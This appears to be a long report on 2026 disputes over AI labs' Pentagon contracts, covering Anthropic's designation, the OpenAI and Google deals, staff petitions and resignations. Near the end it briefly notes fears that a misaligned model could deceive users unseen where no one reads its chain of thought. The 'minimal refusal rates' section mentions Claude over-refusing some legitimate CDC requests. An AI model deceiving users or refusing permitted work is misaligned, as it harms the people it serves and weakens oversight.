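The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls this "highly unusual language". The Pentagon defends it by arguing that elected leaders and the officers under them, not software suppliers, answer for military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

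According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials could ask for an exception to a red line but would have to call the company in real time. No commander would want to depend on that call. Anthropic answered that it had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government could buy elsewhere if it thought the limits were unworkable.

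At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

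On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He cited a law that Congress wrote in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging or subverting national security systems. The Pentagon's instructions for applying it referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

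### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the government appealed a week later. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that the Pentagon had no real basis for fearing sabotage. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

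The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other statute, upholding the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, citing the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at hostile states and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

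The judges disagreed partly because Lin's finding about access concerns models the military already has, while Katsas worried about the stage before delivery, when Anthropic designs each new model. Lin had noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before approving it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss a hidden flaw.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

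### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the deadline approached, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at both companies accused officials of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

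Signatures came in fast:

| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | more than 160 | not separately given here | not separately given here |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | not separately given here | not separately given here | nearly 900 |

The figures come from Axios for 27 February, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) for 28 February, and Fortune (2026) for March. The organisers said they belonged to no AI company or political group and had verified each signature. They let signers withhold their names from the public, so outsiders had to rely on the organisers to confirm those signatures. About half of the signers had withheld their names when the total stood at just over 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

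Far fewer people signed than had petitioned Google over Project Maven, and they asked for less, objecting to two uses rather than to military work as a whole. This made it easier for people who favour military AI to agree with them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Maven, wrote that week that no large language model "in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. But a narrow demand is also easier for a company to say it has met, and OpenAI soon said it had met this one.

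More than 100 Google AI employees sent a letter asking Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to adopt the same two red lines for Gemini, The Decoder reported. A coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union, No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid wrote to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also asked about contracts with US immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg. Some Google and OpenAI staff later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

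"We Will Not Be Divided" showed staff where their counterparts stood. But executives made the decision, and they already knew that Anthropic had refused.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 9 February, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses". The company had spent months deliberating over whether employees would accept it, according to people who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. So management had treated staff opinion as a possible obstacle and concluded that it could go ahead.

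The classified deal followed on 27 February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the Pentagon agreed with the company's principles on surveillance and the use of force, and that "we put them into our agreement" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models*, 2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, gave two reasons for signing. The company thought the US military needed strong AI models because potential adversaries were adopting them, and it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the labs. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

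OpenAI announced three red lines and published part of the contract. The published wording permits "all lawful purposes" and then qualifies each limit:

| Limit as announced | Wording published on 28 February | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring under some constraint, and perhaps data bought from brokers |
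| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Cases where no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that require human approval "under the same authorities" | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |

On this reading, the limits mostly restate the law. The Pentagon could also loosen any limit that depends on its own policy by changing that policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, and that later changes would not weaken it. The published text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. But it names the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws without ruling out later amendments, and it mentions "Department policy" only in general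 terms. The Intercept (2026) objected that neither side would release the contract itself, so outsiders could not settle the question.

OpenAI's technical safeguards gave it a better argument. The models would run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. The company said this would let it verify for itself that nobody crossed the red lines, which Anthropic had never been able to do. It also said that autonomous weapons would need models running on the device itself, which the contract did not cover. This claim is less convincing, because a model in a data centre can send instructions to a weapon over a network. It is also uncertain how freely OpenAI can now adjust its filters. Constantin notes that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's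 prior approval.

In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked within days, Amodei wrote that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them was "straight up lies". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so the memo is better evidence of how angry Anthropic's leadership was than of what OpenAI's contract permits. Fortune reported that Altman, apparently in reply, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

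### The new wording of 2 March

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI published additional contract language that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

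These changes closed one of the clearest gaps, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. The additions did not address autonomous weapons.

It is unclear whether staff brought about the changes. OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to the changes after "widespread backlash" over surveillance, that Altman had approached Michael, and that nobody had yet formally signed the new language. The backlash came from both employees and the public, and no account of the talks separates their influence. Employees probably had some, since OpenAI had earlier worried about whether they would accept military work. But OpenAI kept the contract and revised a clause, whereas the Maven petitioners got Google to let its contract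 expire.

### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

The best-known departure was Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team who had helped build it up. She announced in March that she had resigned on "principle". Her posts, quoted in NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), did not oppose military work in general, and she wrote that "AI has an important role in national security".

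She objected to how OpenAI had reached its decision, saying it had announced the agreement before defining the guardrails well enough. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She did not blame individuals, and expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team".

A spokesperson replied that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and made the company's red lines clear. The spokesperson added that the company recognised people held strong views and would keep discussing the issues with employees and others. This reply addresses critics who think the limits are wrong, but Kalinowski's complaint was that OpenAI had settled them too quickly. Altman largely conceded that point with the words "definitely rushed". Improving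 the wording afterwards could not resolve the complaint, because it would not change how the company had made the decision.

Her case only partly fits Hirschman's account of exit, because she explained her reasons publicly and stayed on good terms with her former colleagues. She planned to keep working on what she called "responsible physical AI". Someone who opposed all defence work would have had a different objection to OpenAI, which more deliberation would not have resolved.

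### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract document that the government had released in a freedom of information lawsuit. The document listed OpenAI's deliverables, including "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version of the contract.

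OpenAI said that it had never agreed to the phrase, that the document was an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, told The Intercept hours later to disregard that, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. The version signed on 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

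The Pentagon evidently wanted such a model. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the phrase, and its denial may well be true. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents came from the government.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took a low refusal rate to mean "little or no safeguards". It may instead mean that a customer doing legitimate work in a sensitive field wants fewer of its requests refused. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But in February OpenAI had told the public and its own staff that the Pentagon would get no model with its "guardrails off", and employees cannot tell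 from a blacked-out page how closely the final terms match that statement.

The contract papers also describe the work of the OpenAI engineers whom the company had presented as a safeguard. The engineers would help government staff install and use the system, and the Pentagon could send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer posted there might catch misuse that nobody in San Francisco would see, but would also be much closer to the use of force than most people who joined OpenAI probably expected.

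### Hiring and morale

Evidence on how the episode affected the two workforces is mostly indirect. At OpenAI, 93 employees had signed the open letter by 28 February, and one senior employee left with a public explanation. Neither fact shows what share of staff left, and people who were content with the contract had little reason to say so. Anthropic told staff in the leaked memo that it had "held our red lines with integrity", which probably pleased those who had joined for its stated values. Any staff who thought the military should be able to use Claude for every lawful purpose had reason to be unhappy with the outcome. The hundreds of signatures from rivals' employees suggest that Anthropic's refusal may have helped it recruit, but most people who approve of a competitor don't leave to join it.

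## Google's classified Pentagon contract, 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had by then spent two months trying to stop it. He had emailed the chief executive, organised a petition, recruited signatories for a court brief and written a 25-page alternative policy.

Much of the story comes only from Turner. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he tells readers to weigh his descriptions with the knowledge that they cannot check them. Press reports do support his account of the petition, the brief, the Pentagon's doubts about Google and the wording of the contract.

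### Two promises about weapons

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that nobody would use the lab's technology for military purposes. An interviewer later described this promise to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, as a contract he had signed, and Hassabis did not dispute that in the answer Turner quotes. Hassabis also tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused. This left Google able to drop the promise whenever it chose.

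DeepMind made the second promise publicly in 2018, when it signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge as an organisation. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it as individuals. Signatories say they will "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

The pledge allows most military work. It is less clear whether someone "supports" autonomous weapons by building a general-purpose model that an army might later put into one. Turner considers the defence that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it, and replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The defence would be easier to accept if the company could find out how the customer used the model.

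### From immigration enforcement to the Pentagon

Turner's campaign began with Google's work for the US Department of Homeland Security, whose officers killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in January 2026. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department, and wanted the company to stop.

A large petition on the issue had already failed. He judged that Google would not much mind losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but would care about a few people it could hardly replace. Dean looked the most promising of these because he was Google's thirtieth employee, co-led the work on Gemini, and had publicly criticised immigration enforcement.

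On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner told them by email that he had no problem with Google working for lawful administrations of either party, but objected to what immigration agents were doing. None of the three replied. The email had few consequences for Turner, apart from making him known to three executives as a critic. He then asked Dean for a lunch, and Dean agreed to one a few weeks later.

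Before they could meet, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner widened his aim to keeping Google from accepting the same terms. On 25 February he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, was more willing. From the stage, Russell called the pressure on Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members. Almost everyone in the hall raised a hand for a statement of support.

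The association never held the poll or made a statement. Turner says that Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim director, gave changing reasons: the association needed more time, it was unsure which principle to cite, and Anthropic had by now spoken for itself. Russell had promised less in public than Turner hoped for. He defended a company's right to refuse a customer, and on whether Google took Anthropic's position, he said "seems like that's up to them". That view is consistent with not telling Google what to do, but it does not explain why the association dropped a poll it had announced.

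### Posts, a petition and a court brief

Inside Google, Turner first posted on 26 February in a channel where DeepMind staff discuss current events. He called on the industry to stand with Anthropic and argued that "lawful" was a weak test, because the Pentagon also considered its deadly strikes on boats off Venezuela lawful. More than 125 colleagues added a heart to the post.

Senior staff read the channel, so Turner could use such posts to make arguments that a research scientist could not easily send them directly. He also used the posts to show colleagues that others shared their discomfort, and the hearts to identify people to approach in private, because he understood that Google frowned on organising through large internal channels. He was open with his managers about his views throughout, and he avoided the press because he thought this was fairer to people like Dean.

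The petition went to Dean, not Pichai, and about 250 people in DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. It is probably the letter that early press reports said had just over 100 signatures. It asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed Anthropic's two red lines, and was mainly meant to show him that he would have support.

Many signatories also opposed warrantless surveillance of people outside the United States. The organisers put that view only in a footnote to improve their chances, and Turner regrets making that concession before bargaining had started. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some signatories were asking for a protection that would not have covered them.

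In March the nonprofit Protect Democracy assembled a brief for Anthropic's lawsuit, in which AI professionals from competing companies told the court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Turner recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from DeepMind and also asked Dean, who signed. This meant that a senior Google executive was publicly backing a rival against a customer Google was negotiating with. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, arguing that if the threat against Anthropic stood, officials could use it on Google next. Google did not file a brief, though Microsoft did.

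### The Pentagon's doubts about Google

On 18 March the New York Times reported, in an article that Turner excerpts, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests. A former official said that the Google signatures on the brief had added to these concerns. Some administration officials feared that Google might sign a broad agreement and then "bow out again".

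The sources are anonymous, but they knew about the talks and had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters. They also suggest that the Maven petition still mattered eight years later. Turner claims some credit for the officials' hesitation because he had brought in Dean and nearly half of the DeepMind signatories, and his claim seems fair.

Whether the hesitation helped the objectors is less clear. It may have delayed the contract by some weeks. But a supplier with a reputation for backing out has a reason to offer firmer assurances, and Google could have accepted weaker limits partly to prove it was reliable. Nobody has published evidence on how the doubts affected the terms.

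### The framework

Turner expected Pichai to be good at calming employees with vague promises, so Dean would need a specific request if he confronted Pichai. Turner took vacation days to write one, and specialists in military and surveillance law commented on drafts. He later published a version that any AI company could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which sets two standards.

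The company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a human exercises appropriate control over each attack. An identifiable and legally accountable person has to form an independent judgement. Even with a person in the chain, a system fails the standard if it produces recommendations too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone to assess them properly. Logistics, research that involves no live targets, and automated defence against incoming missiles are exempt.

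The company's AI may not turn bulk data into profiles, risk scores or threat assessments of anyone who isn't already a subject of investigation based on specific facts. The ban covers data bought from brokers, which OpenAI's first published wording did not rule out. Analysing a particular American, or anyone on US soil, would require a judge's order for that person. The rules for people abroad are looser, especially in war zones.

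A Defense AI Review Body would apply the standards. At least four of its seven members would come from AI research and two from teams that serve government customers. The seventh would come from outside research and engineering, for example a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict. The chief scientist would appoint the members. They would have ten business days to examine a sensitive contract before it was signed, and could take ten more.

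The body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke a standard and the chief executive went ahead anyway, a yearly report to all AI staff would include the number of such overrides. Leaders who wanted to change or dissolve the body would have to give those staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent anyone from weakening it quietly, as Google had done with its 2018 principles. The body's only binding vote was over removing the tools for monitoring a sensitive deployment, which required its approval.

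The framework also contains a limited right to refuse. Any employee assigned to a government deployment could ask whether it complied. If the employee learned that leaders had overridden a finding against the deployment, the company could not require them to keep working on it. This would reduce the uncertainty that secrecy creates, since an engineer could learn that a problem existed without seeing anything classified. It would help less for a researcher who improves Gemini for every customer and has no particular deployment to ask about.

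The Pentagon was unlikely ever to accept the framework because of its limits on networks cut off from the company, as classified networks usually are. Where the company can neither monitor a model nor switch it off, the framework allows only narrow models for jobs such as translation and maintenance, on licences that expire after a year. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence sooner. The framework therefore makes more sense as a reasoned basis for refusing the contract than as a compromise both sides could have signed.

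### Two senior people and no decision

Turner had lunch with Dean in Mountain View on 17 March and proposed that Dean head the Review Body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner discloses nothing else about the conversation.

He had also found several senior employees who signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai, but he avoided depending on them. He reasoned that Google could break up a group threatening to resign by offering a few members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, after which the others would no longer know who was serious. For the same reason, one famous scientist can make a credible threat to leave more easily than twenty less famous ones can. But relying on Dean alone left the plan with no way forward if he refused.

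Because Google's contract contains no binding limits, Turner suspects that Dean never threatened to resign. This inference is weak, since Dean may have pushed hard and lost, or Pichai may have decided that losing him was the smaller risk. Turner also acknowledges that Dean had done more in public than any other Google executive.

On 1 April Turner sent a message about the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not answer at first, but one later referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said a response would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had given suppliers until 8 July to accept its terms, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He got no reply. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. His essay includes no response from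 the policy staff, Dean or Hassabis to what he says about them.

By his account, senior managers had also told him throughout March not to worry, because the leadership shared his concerns and would not agree to "all lawful use". He wrote them a memo predicting that the leadership would agree, citing Google's record of complying with the government in smaller matters, its public contracts and its exposure in antitrust cases. The memo did not persuade them. The managers may have believed what they said, but anyone who trusted them had no reason to act until it was too late.

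### The April letter

More than 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai shortly before the deal, asking him to refuse classified work. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, they wrote that the "only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with inhumane uses was "to reject any classified workloads". About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed under their own names. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified work drew the line in the wrong place.

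This demand went further than the one in February, when staff asked for limits on two uses. It addressed a problem with such limits, since a company that cannot see how a customer uses its model cannot check whether the customer respects them. But it separated the signatories from colleagues who approved of defence work with safeguards, and asked Pichai to give up a whole market.

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October, said at the time that management had responded to staff concerns by encouraging people to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she told Bloomberg, as quoted by IBTimes UK.

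Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon. Unlike the expiry of the Maven contract, the amendment gave staff no date to organise around. Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a Signal group chat, and says Google never announced the deal internally. He wrote on X that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this" (Fortune, 2026).

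### "Should not be used for"

Google has not published the contract. The press report that Turner quotes gives several of its terms, and they can be set beside those OpenAI released in February:

| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The system "will not be used" to direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | The system "should not be used for" them, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
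| Safety filters | OpenAI says that it controls them | Google must help to adjust them at the government's request |

*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay on the dispute, also quotes OpenAI's clause on weapons. "Will not" states an obligation, so a customer who violates it has broken the contract, and the supplier can demand whatever remedy the contract provides. "Should not" states what the parties expect or think proper. Google's sentence similarly opens with an agreement that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which describes a purpose without forbidding anything.

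The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions by the government, which makes it even harder to read the sentence as a prohibition. If an officer used Gemini to choose targets and a Google employee somehow found out, the company could object that the parties had not intended this. But if the Pentagon answered that the use was lawful and that its own oversight was "appropriate", none of the reported terms would let Google stop it.

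Google's sentence covers more cases than OpenAI's because it names target selection and applies even where no existing rule requires human control, but OpenAI has the firmer promise. Turner considers Google's terms weaker because they are not binding, and he is right about enforcement. Google's sentence might still be a concession to staff pressure, since the Pentagon did not need it, but there is no published account of who asked for it.

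Even a binding limit can be hard to enforce. According to Lawfare, many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main rulebook for federal contracts and so lack its standard clauses and dispute procedure. The parties have only the safeguards they negotiated, so judging whether a limit is enforceable requires knowing what kind of agreement contains it.

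Google told staff that it was offering access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The supplier can normally see these requests. Turner suspects that Google will instead install servers inside a sealed military data centre, where it could not see them. In its statement, Google said only that access includes the use of Google's own infrastructure.

If the guess is right, it matters to people worried about catastrophic risk as well as to opponents of war. Reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, is one of the better ways to notice that it is deceiving its users. Turner fears that a military data centre will have nobody trained to do this, and that a misaligned model could easily go unnoticed there. He hopes that the armed forces will develop the expertise themselves.

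### The drone-swarm contest

Google did turn down some military work in the same months. It had been among the successful entrants in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, but on 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing. Its official reason was a lack of resources. Turner quotes a Bloomberg News report citing records that refer to an internal ethics review before the decision.

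His campaign did not cause Google's withdrawal, which came two weeks before he started on the Pentagon deal and also before the open letter from Google and OpenAI staff. Earlier protests are more likely to have contributed, because Google set up its review procedures after Maven, and a review seems to have led the company to give up a chance at a valuable prize.

Reviewers can assess a drone swarm project because its use is obvious, but a contract for any lawful purpose doesn't specify the uses they would need to assess. The military also has no duty to submit each new use for review. So a review process that works well for particular projects may provide very little scrutiny of a general agreement, even if the people who run it are conscientious.

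### Google's reasons

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees the day after the company signed it, as Miller (2026) reports in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. The company said that giving the government access to its commercial models, on "industry-standard practices and terms", was "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

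By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune, and only Anthropic had refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, said after the dispute with Anthropic that the department would "never again" depend on a single supplier. Having several suppliers also reduced what Google staff could hope to achieve, because the military could have used other models if Google had refused.

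Hassabis gave the fullest defence, in an interview that Turner quotes at length. He denied that he had compromised on the 2014 promise. He said the world had become much more dangerous, and he no longer thought anyone could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He argued that Google therefore needed to work with governments, which would also help it work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He said the company's principles had not changed. The fundamental one had always been that the benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", and Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

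He had explained his distrust of fixed rules in remarks for the book *The Infinity Machine*. After Google refused to give DeepMind a separate structure, he came to think that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis anyway, and that rules written years ahead tend to set limits in the wrong places. He preferred to build trust with Google's leaders and be present when they made decisions.

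This argument has some merit. A total ban on military use would have ruled out missile defence, which even Turner's framework allows. Hassabis may be as convinced that democracies need this technology as Turner is that the contract is wrong.

Google's principles did change, however, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new ones, which omitted the earlier pledges on weapons and surveillance. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that people cannot argue themselves out of it later. Hassabis's test of whether benefits outweigh harms is also difficult to apply, because Google has to know what the Pentagon does with its models, and the reported contract does not require anyone to tell Google.

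Turner also disputes that being willing to work with governments justifies accepting this contract. Even if the United States must adopt autonomous weapons or lose to authoritarian states, he says, Google could supply its AI for some uses and decline others, or sign and then lobby Congress for legal safeguards. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows what Google might have risked by declining some uses, but signing and then lobbying would have carried much less risk.

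### Turner and Mayrhofer leave

Turner thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed. After it signed, he "just couldn't do any more work". The office "felt like a memory" on his next visit. On his last day he posted in the discussion channel about the gap between Hassabis's words and the changes to the principles. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay on 15 July.

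His resignation came too late to influence the contract, and he had never expected Google to care about losing a research scientist. Leaving freed him to describe the campaign in public, which he had refused to do while he still hoped to change the decision from inside.

René Mayrhofer, the director responsible for Android platform security who had accused management of losing its moral compass, announced his departure in June. His objection went further than that of Turner, who would have accepted a military contract with proper limits. Business Today (2026) quotes a statement in which Mayrhofer wrote "I am a pacifist" and said he had decided long ago not to work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare". He said harming people was "not something that I can or will be involved with".

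He also criticised how Google made decisions. According to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*, he wrote that top management had quietly given up its carbon-neutral goal because of the energy AI models use, and that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company". As a pacifist, he would have objected to the contract even if Google had discussed it openly, but the secrecy gave him a separate reason to lose confidence in his employer. He agreed to stay until 31 August to hand over his projects, and planned to keep working on privacy, encryption and digital identity.

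### Kirsch and Liguori leave

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal while he still worked there, saying he was "ashamed" of it, eWeek reported. Business Today wrote in June that he was leaving for reasons like Mayrhofer's, but Turner still described him as a current colleague in July, and Kirsch left later in the year. In his essay "Trust is not Governance", he had reached the same view as Turner, that Hassabis's involvement in decision-making had achieved little.

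Liguori took the longest to leave, and her dispute with Google began before the Pentagon deal. She joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. She knew nothing then about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and learned what it involved while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she came to describe her own work as "building the nice face of the devil". On this view, her project was part of the problem because its benign purpose made the company look better than it was.

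When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how a team devoted to AI for good could avoid discussing Nimbus. A senior manager turned down her request to raise it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says someone deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. In October 2025, leaked documents indicated that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to warn Israel if a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israeli data. She signed the letter to Pichai in April 2026, the same month Google signed the contract.

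Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after news of the contract broke. She used sick leave and holiday to stay away, and formally resigned on 20 October. Breese quotes her as saying that there was value in fighting from inside, but that the mental toll had become too great. She said her "level of disgust" with the company was "just incompatible" with staying. Her history fits Epstein and Hamric's idea that each episode of distress starts from a higher level than the last, though one person's account cannot confirm it.

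In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and raised concerns beyond military contracts. She wrote that she could imagine a world in which AI helped to decarbonise power grids and protect ecosystems, "but it's not this world". Rushing to deploy AI agents in this one would "definitely be a net evil". Her reasons for leaving concerned current practice, as Biddle stresses, but by October she had also stopped believing in the general project of a frontier lab, and she might not have gone back even if Google had cancelled the contract.

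Liguori spoke to reporters although she had signed a lifelong agreement not to disparage Google. She said the risk of a lawsuit worried her more than dismissal ever had.

### Dean's departure and the number who left

Dean left Google in August, after 27 years, to found a company with three other leading researchers. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive around the same time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some DeepMind employees saw these changes as a further loss of the division's independence.

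Some people in the field wondered whether the Pentagon contract had influenced Dean's decision to leave. He said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the group, and that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information connects it to the deal. Dean's wish to leave may at least mean that if he had threatened to resign in March, the threat would have been believable.

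In July, Turner knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left over the contract. More have left since. In October the BBC reported, according to EconoTimes, that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, in addition to two researchers whose departures had drawn attention. Neither account gives a total, and people who leave quietly rarely say why.

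## The union campaign at Google DeepMind in London

Other staff who objected to Google's military contracts stayed at DeepMind and tried to form a union. Turner's plan had depended on one senior person confronting the chief executive, whereas the organisers wanted to use the support of many colleagues and a law that could oblige Google to negotiate. They hope to make DeepMind the first frontier lab with a recognised union. But they mainly want a say in who uses their work, and British law only obliges employers to bargain over pay, hours and holiday.

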